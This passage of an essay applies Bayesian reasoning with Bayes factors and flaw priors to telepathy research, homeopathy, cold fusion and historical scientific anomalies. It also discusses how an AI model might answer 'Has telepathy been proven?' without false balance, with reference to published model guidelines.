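| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.005% | 0.0002% |

A model that uses this table shouldn't also reduce the Bayes factor for selective publication, because the flaw prior already covers it.

### Why the flaw prior matters so much

In the right-hand column, the data only double the probability of psi when its prior is low. Someone who gives a flaw a 50% chance expects a positive average about half the time even without psi, so finding one isn't very surprising. Under Jaynes's ceiling, no data could multiply a low prior for psi by more than about 1 divided by the flaw prior.

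In *Are We All Bayesians?*, Utts (2011) analysed 56 ganzfeld studies with 709 hits in 2,124 sessions, a hit rate of 33.4%. She imagined a sceptic who began 95% certain that the true hit rate was below 25.5%. After seeing the data, the sceptic's estimate was still only 25.8%, which Utts offers as a reason why data don't persuade sceptics. But a reasonable sceptic can accept that the hit rate in these studies was well above the 25% expected by chance and doubt only that psi was the cause, since sensory leakage or badly shuffled pictures would raise it too.

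Most of the evidence about the flaw prior points to a number closer to 1 in 2 than to 1 in 100. A flaw could explain the average by adding only about three hits per hundred sessions. SCORE roughly estimates that nearly half of ordinary published claims in the social and behavioural sciences weren't real, and there is no special reason to expect those fields to be worse than parapsychology. Psi hypotheses also succeed much less often when researchers register them in advance.

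On the other side, Honorton's computer-controlled experiments succeeded despite better controls, although the 30 later studies in *Does Psi exist?*, from seven independent laboratories, didn't confirm them. Tressoldi and Storm set out to include every ganzfeld study since 1974, so their average probably already contains most of these 30. A model that also used them to raise the flaw prior would count them twice, which isn't a problem with SCORE's results.

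### Counting a failed test of a different ability

The Transparent Psi Project's null result should count partly, but not fully, against telepathy. The project tested precognition, but proponents use "psi" for both and often expect them to have a common cause.

Let q be the probability that precognition would work in an experiment like Bem's if telepathy works in the ganzfeld. The project's data favoured chance by 72 to 1. If the two abilities go together, telepathy takes the full penalty of 1/72, and if they don't, it takes none. The Bayes factor for telepathy is therefore

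q × 1/72 + (1 − q)

This assumes that precognition almost certainly doesn't exist if telepathy doesn't. With q = 0.2 the factor is 0.80, and with q = 0.5 it is 0.51, which turns a prior of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 2,000. A stronger null result would hardly change this, since the factor for q = 0.5 would fall only to 0.50 even if the project had favoured chance by a million to one.

Proponents can't easily set q close to zero. Tressoldi and Storm pooled 81 results on telepathy with 27 on clairvoyance and five on precognition, which makes sense only if the three are related. The same q also has to apply to successes. If the project had favoured precognition by 72 to 1, a q of 0.5 would have multiplied the odds of telepathy against chance by about 36.

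### Why the studies can't be multiplied together

A model that multiplies the Bayes factors from several studies can soon reach near-certainty, but this is valid only if the studies are independent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses a police line-up to show how assuming independence can mislead. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

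If ten independent witnesses all chose the same suspect, their agreement would favour guilt by about 800,000 to 1. In the model with biased line-ups, starting from a 50% probability of guilt, the probability is 94% after three unanimous witnesses but only about 59% after ten. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. The probability falls because so much agreement is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one, and a biased line-up provides no evidence about guilt.

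Ganzfeld studies disagree with one another far more than these witnesses do, so they aren't suspiciously unanimous. But they can still share a bias, such as a procedure that leaks information about the target to the participant. In that case, further successes can't help distinguish psi from the leak.

Studies can also share a laboratory, which makes even the evidence against luck weaker than it looks. If all of Utts's 2,124 sessions were independent and had the same chance of a hit, they would favour her 33.4% hit rate over the 25% expected from luck by about 10¹⁶ to 1. But she estimates that the true hit rates of 90% of studies lie between 18% and 50%, and concludes that the simple model may not be appropriate.

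Tressoldi and Storm's model allows the true effect to vary between results, but it treats their 113 results as independent, although they came from only 46 principal investigators. They estimate that about 64% of the variation among results is more than luck would produce. If half of that excess comes from differences between investigators, two results from the same person have a correlation of about 0.3. The number of independent results that the collection is worth is then

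n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of results, m is the average number per investigator and ρ is the correlation. With n = 113, m = 2.46 and ρ = 0.3, this gives about 79. The average effect becomes less certain, and by a rough calculation the Bayes factor falls from 90 to about 20.

### Averaging over the assumptions

An AI model could report one cell of the earlier table, but nothing in the data justifies choosing only that one. Statisticians handle the same problem by averaging over models. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis with four models, with or without an average effect and with or without real differences between studies. The method takes a weighted average of how probable the data are under the two models with an effect, and divides it by the same average for the two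 without one. This gives a Bayes factor that doesn't depend on deciding whether the studies differ.

They also recommend recalculating the Bayes factor over a range of expected effect sizes. For the ganzfeld, it would fall from 90 to about 18 under the curve that Bem and colleagues used for precognition, a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 0.30. No expected effect size could give more than about 250, since the p-value of the average is 0.0009.

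Other averages include models of selective publication. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026), which uses nutrition research as its main example, combines models that include this bias with models that don't. Tressoldi and Storm's robust Bayesian analysis combined one model of each kind, and the interval around its estimate ran from 0.00 to 0.12.

None of these methods includes sensory leakage or fraud, so a language model has to average over those itself. It is easy to do this wrongly. Take a psi prior of 1 in 1,000 and give equal weight to flaw priors of 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. The two answers were 4.5% and 0.2%, and their plain average is 2.4%. But the data were 23 times as probable under the higher flaw prior, because the totals in the two calculations were 45.6 and 1.98. After seeing the data, the model should give the higher flaw prior 96% of the weight. The correct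 average is

0.09 / [(1.979 + 45.589) / 2] = 0.4%

The same answer comes from averaging the two flaw priors first, which gives 25.5%, and doing the calculation once.

The full calculation for telepathy in the ganzfeld can now include every adjustment:

1. The average psi prior, from the range defended earlier, is about 1 in 900.
2. The failed precognition project, with q = 0.5, roughly halves it to 1 in 1,800.
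3. The Bayes factor against luck is 20, after allowing for shared investigators.
4. The flaw prior is 25.5%.

Psi then gets a weight of 0.011, a flaw 5.1 and luck 0.74, so the probability of psi is about 0.2%. Using the original Bayes factor of 90 instead of 20 would barely change this, because it raises the weights of psi and a flaw by the same factor. With a flaw prior of 1 in 100, the probability of psi would be about 0.9%. These results are all under 1%, but a reader who gives both psi and a flaw a prior of 1 in 100 would rightly end up much higher.

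### A probability for each layer of the claim

The model can now put a number on each layer of the ganzfeld claim.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers have published positive ganzfeld results | practically 100% |
| Something other than luck raised the published average | 87% to 97% |
| A new preregistered psi hypothesis will find support | about 16% |
| Psi causes the extra ganzfeld hits | about 0.2% |

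The range in the second row comes from Bayes factors of 20 and 90. The 16% is the success rate in the Edinburgh registry, for which Wiseman and Watt give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 25%. This rate covers psi hypotheses of every kind, so a forecaster should adjust it for the design and size of a particular ganzfeld study.

Psi accounts for very little of the 16%. If a test would detect real psi 80% of the time, psi contributes 0.16 percentage points. Luck contributes about 4 points. The remaining 12 or so would have to come from flaws that registration doesn't prevent. If the next test succeeds, the probability of psi should therefore rise only to about 1%.

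### What a convincing result would look like

The statistician I. J. Good published 20 articles on extrasensory perception in one of his books. According to *I. J. Good corner* (2025), a blog post about the book, he expected the claims to be generally accepted if they became "readily repeatable by other experimenters". *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the chapter in which Jaynes discusses Gloria Stewart, explains how Good used probability theory backwards to measure a person's beliefs. The person imagines that psi and chance are the only possible explanations, and asks how much evidence would bring them to even odds. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes gives his own prior for extrasensory perception as about 10⁻¹⁰.

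If the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting psi and a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, a success has a Bayes factor of 16, as before. That holds only if the controls rule out every flaw. If tests succeed 16% of the time without psi, which is close to the registry's present rate, the Bayes factor is only 5.

| Starting probability of psi | Successes needed, all flaws ruled out | Successes needed at the registry's rate |
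|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 500 (the estimate above) | 3 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 9 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 | 15 |

In the tightly controlled case, each failure cancels slightly more than half the evidence from one success, so three successes and two failures are weaker evidence than two successes alone.

These numbers are small, and even a severe sceptic could name them in advance. Making the successes independent is harder. Because of Jaynes's ceiling, someone with a prior of 1 in 1,000 would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the experiments share no undetected flaw. With a prior of one in a million, reaching the required confidence would probably take several teams, including sceptical ones, using different software, targets and methods of randomisation.

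The experiments would also have to be larger than proponents suggest. Tressoldi and Storm recommend at least 245 sessions for an 80% chance of success, but that would be enough only if the effect were 6.8 percentage points above chance, as they mistakenly state. With their actual average effect, about 3 points, an experiment of 245 sessions would succeed only about a third of the time, and an 80% chance would take roughly 1,160 sessions. Three experiments of that size would need nearly three quarters as many sessions as all the studies in their collection combined.

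A cheaper test may be possible with participants chosen for traits such as earlier success or belief in psi. Telepathy studies that chose participants this way had an average effect of 0.14.

Tressoldi and Storm counted any screening for a characteristic that researchers thought would help. They suggest that 50 sessions would be enough for such a study, but it would need about 330 for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, so three experiments would need about 1,000. The larger effect comes from a comparison they made after seeing their results, so it may shrink in a new test. A preregistered study of 330 sessions that failed to find the effect would count against this version of the claim by nearly 5 to 1.

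## Testing rules of belief on other anomalies

The 0.2% estimate for telepathy required two priors, an adjusted Bayes factor and a lot of reading. A model could do far less work by repeating what most scientists think or averaging the published studies. Psi is a poor test of these shortcuts because there is no settled answer to check them against. But scientists have settled or nearly settled other anomalies, and nobody should rely on a rule for telepathy if it fails on those.

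### Five rules a model could follow

Under the consensus rule, a model looks up textbooks, expert surveys and statements from scientific bodies, and gives the claim roughly the probability that experts seem to give it. Experts have usually read far more of the evidence than a model can find in one search, and a few enthusiasts can't easily sway a whole profession.

Under the averaging rule, the model pools the published studies and accepts the claim if the combined effect is significant. This leaves little room for prejudice, and doctors judge ordinary drugs in much the same way.

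The mechanism rule is to reject any effect that no known mechanism could produce. The best argument for it is that physics and chemistry rest on far more evidence than any single disputed body of research.

Under the tiny-prior rule, a model gives every claim that conflicts with established science a prior probability of, say, one in a million, then multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor against chance. Every such claim faces the same high standard, but enough data can still meet it.

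A model following the weighing rule repeats the calculation that gave 0.2% for telepathy, with new priors for the claim and for a hidden flaw. This is the only one of the five rules that requires the model to consider other explanations for the result.

No rule could be right about everything from the start. In 1790, for example, a sensible person could doubt that stones fall from the sky. A good rule keeps the probability of a false claim low however many papers support it, and raises the probability of a true claim when the decisive evidence appears.

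### Homeopathy as a null field

The physician Samuel Hahnemann introduced homeopathy in 1796. *Working with patients' treatment expectations* explains his view that a substance that causes a symptom in healthy people cures it in the sick, so a remedy for insomnia may start from caffeine. He also held that diluting and shaking a remedy makes it stronger. Diluting a substance a hundredfold twelve times reduces it by a factor of 10²⁴, which probably leaves none of its molecules, and many remedies are diluted much further. A model following the mechanism rule would reject homeopathy at once, and so would one following the consensus rule.

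The averaging rule fails when tested on homeopathy. Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023) examined 50 placebo-controlled trials and found that patients on homeopathic remedies did better than patients on placebo by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.51), so the average treated patient did better than about 64% of the placebo group. They treated homeopathy as a null field, meaning one with no true effects to find. *Uncovering Null Effects in Null Fields* (Erdfelder, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) quotes their conclusion that the figure shows "the average impact of the bias present in the field".

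Other reviewers have taken such averages at face value. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, concludes that homeopathy has effects beyond placebo and that the evidence for it is at least as good as the evidence for 90% of medical interventions. One of the analyses it covers, *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* (2017), pooled 54 trials and found a small significant effect. But only three of those trials were reliable, and together they showed no significant effect.

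The tiny-prior rule does better, though not as well as its strictness suggests. The confidence interval puts the average about 4.7 standard errors above zero, so the largest possible Bayes factor against luck is exp(4.7²/2), or roughly 64,000. That could raise a prior of one in a million to 6%. Allowing for a hidden flaw, as the weighing rule does, prevents credulity here better than a very low prior. A reader using that rule could start with a prior a thousand times higher, at 1 in 1,000, give a hidden flaw a prior of 1 in 2, and still end at only 0.2%.

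### What a null field can measure

The average published effect in any field is the true effect plus the average bias. If the true effect is zero, the published average equals the average bias, so researchers can measure that bias directly.

Erdfelder and colleagues object that the amount of bias depends on how one calculates the average. Their model has two unknowns, the true effect and the proportion of results that researchers publish only if significant. It puts the true effect at 0.05, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16, so selective publication could account for nearly all of the 0.36. *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy*, which compared trial registries with the published literature, also concludes that poor reporting may make the remedies look better than they are.

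However, selective publication is unlikely to be the only cause. If homeopathy has no effect and a typical trial has 50 patients, it would take roughly a thousand unpublished trials to lift the average of 50 published ones to 0.36. Flexible analysis and poor blinding probably contributed, since they can also produce a surplus of significant results.

Erdfelder and colleagues take their near-zero estimate as support for calling homeopathy a null field, and they also recommend using null fields to validate such corrections. Doing both with the same trials would be circular, because the evidence that the field is null would depend on the correction being tested.

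The chemistry of dilution helps with this problem, because it would count against homeopathic remedies even if nobody had ever run a trial. A comparison with ordinary medicine helps too. *Against all odds* describes a 2005 study in which Shang and colleagues matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional treatments for similar disorders. In the larger trials of better quality, the odds ratio was 0.88 for homeopathy (interval 0.65 to 1.19) and 0.58 for conventional medicine (interval 0.39 to 0.85), where a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. The comparison could have favoured homeopathy, but only the conventional treatments still had a clear benefit.

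In the title of a reply, *Homeopathy*, Davidson (2024) asks whether the field is null or an effective psychotherapy. A long talk with a sympathetic practitioner may well help people. But in a placebo-controlled trial both groups normally have the same consultation, so that can't explain why the remedy group did better.

Calling parapsychology a null field would be more seriously circular, because the question is whether psi exists. Anyone who assumes that it doesn't can label the ganzfeld average of 0.074 "bias", but then no positive result could ever count in favour of psi. Homeopathy can still show how much bias a peer-reviewed literature may contain. Its 0.36 converts to about 0.18 on the scale of the ganzfeld studies, more than twice the ganzfeld average. This makes a hidden flaw a credible explanation for the ganzfeld hits. Simply subtracting the homeopathy figure from the ganzfeld average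 would not be valid, though, because patients who rate their own symptoms introduce different errors from receivers who choose pictures.

### Cold fusion from 1989 to 2019

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had used palladium electrodes to pass electricity through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could release. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and physicists had largely dismissed the claim within months.

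An error in measuring heat can recur in every run, so the excess heat may be many standard errors above zero without any fusion. The Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis suspected that the cell had local hot spots, that it was releasing chemically stored energy, and that control experiments were lacking. Luck was never the main rival explanation, but a model using the tiny-prior rule would treat it as the only alternative to fusion. A few careful but wrongly calibrated runs could then lead the model to accept fusion.

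Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists dismissed cold fusion too soon. They disclose that some of them work in the field. They cite the physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, while the field's own members avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their opponents. A consensus is weaker evidence when few of the people who share it have examined the data. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess the evidence, and a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred.

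They also argue that scientists should set a lower bar for a claim when wrongly rejecting it would be costly. This is a good reason to fund research on the claim, but not to believe it. If cheap fusion would be worth a trillion dollars, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is worth $100 million, but the chance is still 1 in 10,000. George Musser reports in Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) that a journal had just rejected Price's paper, "as if to prove his point". But journals also reject weak papers, so the rejection is little evidence either way.

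According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), Google gave about 30 researchers $10 million to re-examine cold fusion, starting in 2015. Other groups had said that nickel powder heated in hydrogen gives off excess energy, but the researchers tested 420 samples and found none. They also repeated an experiment that had supposedly produced tritium, a by-product of fusion, and saw no increase in tritium. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, their 2019 article in *Nature*, reports no evidence of the effect so far.

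The team's results count less against the original palladium claim. Proponents had long held that palladium must absorb about 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom for the heat to appear, and the team exceeded this ratio only twice in several dozen tests. If a real effect had just a 10% chance of appearing under such conditions, the failure lowers its odds by only a tenth. The proponents' excuse is at least testable, because they specify a ratio at which the heat should appear.

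### What the 2025 and 2026 experiments claimed

Six years later, members of the same team published *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025) in *Nature*. They fired deuterium ions at one side of a palladium target. When they also used electrolysis to push deuterium in from the other side, the fusion rate rose by 15%, 11% and 18% in three targets. A model that had read only the headlines could easily take this positive result as a vindication of Fleischmann and Pons.

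| | 1989 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What was meant to cause the fusion | Electrolysis alone | A beam of ions at 30,000 electronvolts |
| Main evidence | Heat | Neutrons |
| Claim | More energy out than in | A fusion rate about 15% higher |
| Energy out for each unit put in | More than 1 | About 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Nobody disputes that such a beam causes fusion, which physicists first achieved this way in 1934. When Chen and colleagues switched the beam off, the neutron count fell from 184 a second to the background level, even though the palladium still held its deuterium. When they used ordinary water instead of heavy water for the electrolysis, the rate dropped by 88%, which confirms that the extra deuterium mattered.

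The supplement to their paper says that the electrolysis "produces a net energy gain", a phrase that could mislead readers if a model quoted it carelessly. It means only that the ratio of output to input rose slightly. The electrolysis used an extra 0.76 watts and added about a billionth of a watt of fusion power. Berlinguette, who led the work, writes in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the apparatus is not an energy-generating device. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) likewise says that the team measured no heat and that the experiment used more energy than it created. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, calls the experiments "nothing like those of Fleischmann and Pons".

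The heat claimed in 1989 would require far more fusion than the 2025 apparatus achieved. One watt of heat from this reaction takes about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, 160 million times the 2025 rate. About half of them would normally release a neutron, and the radiation would be dangerous to anyone in the room. Proponents therefore need a form of fusion that makes heat with hardly any neutrons.

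A newer result is harder to explain. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils at lower and lower energies. The fusion rate should have kept falling steeply, but below 2,500 electronvolts it levelled off at roughly 10¹⁸ times the rate for bare nuclei. Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* reports that two independent detectors picked up the fusion products, and that a group led from Poland had already seen a similar plateau with a different technique. The rate is still far too low to be a source of energy.

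The two groups disagree about the cause. The American team suspects that electrons in the metal's damaged surface shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. Konrad Czerski, of the Polish group, argues that some of the deuterium is fusing at ordinary thermal energies. If he is right, a form of cold fusion exists, but it produces very little heat.

A model following the mechanism rule would have to reject the plateau until physicists agree on an explanation, despite the independent confirmation. The weighing rule lets the model judge each claim separately. The plateau is probably real, fusion at thermal energies is an open question, and the heat reported in 1989 was almost certainly not fusion.

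### Three anomalies that scientists accepted

In 1768 people near Lucé in France saw a stone fall from the sky. Antoine Lavoisier and two other members of the Paris academy examined it and decided that lightning had struck a rock on the ground. The German physicist Ernst Chladni collected many such reports in a 1794 book and argued that the stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found nickel in stones from several falls far apart, which made them resemble one another and not the local rocks. In April 1803 some 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot mapped where they lay and questioned witnesses in different villages, and his report persuaded most remaining doubters, 35 years after the fall at Lucé. Nobody yet knew where the stones came from, and volcanoes on the Moon were a popular guess.

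Continental drift took much longer. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass, and pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists could explain the fossils with land bridges that had since sunk, and the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Around 1930 Arthur Holmes offered a better mechanism, slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, but it changed few minds.

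Measurements of the sea floor persuaded most geologists that continents move. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should record reversals of the Earth's magnetic field as matching stripes on either side. A survey published in 1966 showed a highly symmetrical pattern across a ridge in the South Pacific, which sunken land bridges couldn't explain. Most geologists had accepted the idea by about 1970, nearly 60 years after Wegener proposed it.

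The bacterial explanation for stomach ulcers took about a decade to be accepted. Doctors blamed acid and stress, and many thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. In 1983 the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall described a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, that they had found in patients with stomach inflammation. Nearly everyone with an ulcer had it, but it might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed inflammation but not an ulcer, so his experiment gave little evidence on whether the bacterium causes ulcers.

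Treatment trials were much better evidence. If the bacteria didn't cause ulcers, killing them shouldn't stop ulcers from returning. In an Austrian double-blind trial published in 1993, ulcers came back within a year in 8% of patients who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took placebos. With about 50 patients in each group, the largest possible Bayes factor against luck is more than a trillion. Smaller trials had produced similar results since the late 1980s. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

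Suppose a cautious doctor in 1993 thought the bacterial theory had a 5% chance of being true, and that there was a 1% chance of a flaw big enough to produce such a gap. The trial practically rules out luck, so the theory's probability rises to 0.05/0.06, or 83%. If a second team then got the same result using controls that would catch nine in ten such flaws, the probability would rise to 98%.

### Why vindicated claims don't supply a base rate

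Proponents of psi often mention such cases to show that experts have been wrong before. Quartz's *Scientific discoveries rejected before proven right* lists 20 of them and calls the pattern of rejection and acceptance "regular". But someone who chooses cases because they ended in acceptance will find acceptance every time. To estimate the chance that a rejected claim is true, we need

vindicated claims / (vindicated claims + failed claims)

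and the list supplies only the first number. If 20 other rejected claims failed, the chance is 50%. If 19,980 failed, it is 0.1%. People remember the vindicated claims because they ended up in textbooks, while most failures left little trace. The argument also applies equally to every rejected claim, true or false, so it can't raise the odds of any particular one.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by citing only discredited findings. In 1953 the chemist Irving Langmuir gave a lecture on "pathological science" that included Rhine's card experiments and N-rays, a form of radiation that dozens of French scientists believed they had seen. Neither a list like his nor a list of vindicated anomalies shows how often anomalous findings turn out to be right.

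Nobody seems to have counted both kinds properly. In *How Common Are Science Failures?*, the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander at least tries to define a science failure. Scientists must have stubbornly resisted a correct theory that was already well known and had many supporters, mostly outside the scientific establishment. The bacterial theory of ulcers hardly meets that standard, since its main supporters were doctors who published in leading medical journals, though it is one of the best examples under a looser standard.

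The outcomes can also be hard to score. Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015) discusses the journalist Gary Taubes, whose main theory about low-carbohydrate diets and obesity has not held up well, although nutrition scientists have moved towards some of his other views. Similarly, cold fusion's claim about heat may turn out to be wrong while its idea about metals turns out to be vaguely right.

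To get a usable base rate, researchers would need a list of disputed claims that was fixed before the outcomes were known, such as every anomaly reported in certain journals in 1950, and would then have to trace what happened to each one. The count would include the failures, but the reference-class problem would remain.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Homeopathy | Fusion heat, 1989 | Meteorites | Continental drift | Ulcer bacteria |
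|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Right | Right | Right after 1803 | Right by about 1970 | Right from 1994 |
| Averaging | Wrong | Unreliable | Nothing to pool | Nothing to pool | Right once trials existed |
| Mechanism | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong for decades | Wrong at first |
| Tiny prior | Up to 6% | Wrong | Right after 1803 | Right from 1966 | Right from 1993 |
| Weighing | Right | Right | Right after 1803 | Right from 1966 | Right from 1993 |

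The consensus rule does surprisingly well. Experts resisted all three true claims for years, but they changed their minds fairly quickly once there was decisive evidence. The rule is the best shortcut for a model that has time for only one search. It works badly when experts have stopped investigating, as many had with fusion in metals, and it can't help with a claim that no expert has examined.

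The weighing rule has the best results partly because sensible inputs are easy to choose when one knows the answer. A doctor who initially gave the bacterial theory a probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, and a flaw 5% instead of 1%, would have given the theory 9% after the 1993 trial instead of 83%. Harold Jeffreys, a leading geophysicist who helped to found modern Bayesian statistics, thought the Earth too rigid for continents to move and rejected continental drift until his death in 1989.

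The rule also takes more work to apply than the consensus rule. For homeopathy, a model has to find out which trials were reliable, how many went unpublished and what remains after dilution, whereas applying the consensus rule takes a minute. The extra work is worthwhile when a user asks about the data themselves or when experts disagree. Fixing both priors before looking at the results limits the model's freedom to adjust them afterwards, but the model should also repeat the calculation with the priors that an informed opponent would choose. If the two answers are as far apart as 9% and 83%, it should report both.

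## Answering a person who asks

A model may have read dozens of papers to estimate that there is about a 0.2% chance telepathy is real, but a user who asks a short question probably wants a short answer. A good reply covers, in one paragraph, what researchers have published, what happened in stricter tests, how likely the claim is, and what would change that estimate.

### Three answers to "Has telepathy been proven?"

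A credulous model might reply with these five sentences.

| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Yes, peer-reviewed experiments have proven telepathy." | Positive results exist, but they don't show that telepathy caused them. |
| "In 78 ganzfeld studies, people picked the right picture far more often than chance." | The hit rate was about 28%, against 25% for guessing, so "far" is wrong. |
| "The odds that telepathy is real are about 90 to 1." | This mistakes a Bayes factor against luck for the odds of telepathy. |
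| "The result passed four tests for publication bias, so missing studies can't explain it." | Selective publication as strong as is common in psychology nearly could. |
| "Sceptics refuse to look at the data." | Some do, but Hyman and Wiseman have examined the experiments in detail. |

A dismissive model starts better and then goes wrong.

| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "No, telepathy has not been proven." | None. |
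| "No study has ever found evidence for it." | False. Bem and Honorton's 1994 experiments had a hit rate of 32%. |
| "All the positive results came from fraud or incompetence." | Critics exposed Soal, and Levy confessed, but nobody has shown this for most of the others. |
| "It would break the laws of physics, so it is impossible." | The conflict with physics justifies a low prior, not a prior of zero. |
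| "Every preregistered test has failed." | False. In the Edinburgh registry, 14 of 42 experiments supported at least one hypothesis. |

A calibrated answer could be this short:

> No. In dozens of published experiments, people trying to receive a picture by telepathy chose the right one about 28% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Unpublished failures or flaws in the experiments could produce a gap that small. When psi researchers register their predictions in advance, far fewer of their experiments succeed, and the largest preregistered tests of a related claim, precognition, didn't confirm it. The chance that telepathy explains the extra correct choices is probably well under 1%. Three large, successful experiments by independent teams, with controls that sceptics had accepted beforehand, could make that explanation more likely than not.

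This answer has weaknesses too. The fourth sentence uses tests of precognition, which count only partly against telepathy. The fifth gives a number without the priors behind it, and a reader with different priors could reasonably reach a much higher one. The model should explain this if the user asks where the number came from. The last sentence assumes that the controls rule out every flaw.

Developers may not want a model to give a percentage at all. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, told models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them (OpenAI, 2025). That suits most conversations, but one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 30% and another 1%, and for telepathy the difference matters. "Well under 1%" is a reasonable compromise, since it sounds natural and doesn't suggest that anyone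 can tell 0.2% from 0.3%.

### False balance and false support

False balance means presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence favours one of them. Every part of "Some scientists believe in telepathy, others are sceptical, and the debate continues" is true, but a reader could easily conclude that telepathy has about a 50% chance of being real, which is 250 times too high.

OpenAI's 2025 rule was to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. An AI system can't apply this literally to the length of an answer, because a view due 0.2% of the attention would get less than half a word in a 200-word reply. Someone who asks about telepathy needs to hear about the experiments, and describing them may take up most of the answer. The answer should still make clear how likely the claim is to be true.

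The opposite fault is to support a correct verdict with false statements. Opper's *Does the empirical evidence support the existence of psi phenomenon?*, a page on an AI vendor's website, shows answers from six models, all of them "No". Several of the reasons given don't match the record.

| Model | Reason it gave | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Psi fails in preregistered trials, such as Wagenmakers and colleagues (2011) and Hyman (2010) | Neither paper is a trial. The first reanalysed Bem's data and the second was a reply to a meta-analysis. |
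| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence such as the ganzfeld meta-analyses becomes negligible after correction for publication bias | Two of the published corrections raised the ganzfeld estimate. |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ganzfeld effects approach zero in high-quality studies | This fits Milton and Wiseman's 30 studies, but Honorton's computer-controlled experiments scored 32%. |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nobody has ever demonstrated a psi effect under strict controls | True if "demonstrated" means "settled", but many readers will think no strict test ever had a positive result. |

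GPT-5 gave the most careful answer, which was that some studies had reported telepathy and precognition, that the effects typically shrink or disappear under tighter controls, and that this doesn't make psi impossible. None of the six gave a probability. Opper's page has only one answer per model, so it can't show how often models make such mistakes, and developers have since released newer models.

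Bad reasons matter even when the conclusion is good. A user who has been told that no positive study exists can find *Telecommunication Telepathy* with one search, and may then distrust the verdict as well as the reason. If the model based its "No" on the absence of positive studies, it also has no way to defend that answer when the user produces one.

### Rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Wikipedia

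OpenAI replaced its 2025 rules on 29 October 2026 and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The current version groups its guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. Approaching questions objectively remains a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't guess that the user wants one. OpenAI had already clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "Why is telepathy stronger between twins?" assumes that telepathy exists and is stronger between twins, and a model that answers by explaining why accepts both assumptions.

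In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new rules similar in practice to the old ones. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The 2025 version had a similar weakness, since its example of a factual question was whether the Earth is flat, a claim that, unlike telepathy, doesn't have 78 studies and a registered report behind it. The 2025 rules also allowed a model to explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, which would be inaccurate for telepathy because there is some weak evidence for it.

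The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement and character than on separate rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and must not present false balance. Under Wikipedia's guideline on fringe theories, editors should not make a fringe theory look more widely accepted than it is, and should be wary of journals that exist mainly to promote one viewpoint. Wikipedia's ban on original research would also prevent an editor from adding the 0.2% estimate to an article unless a reliable source had published it first.

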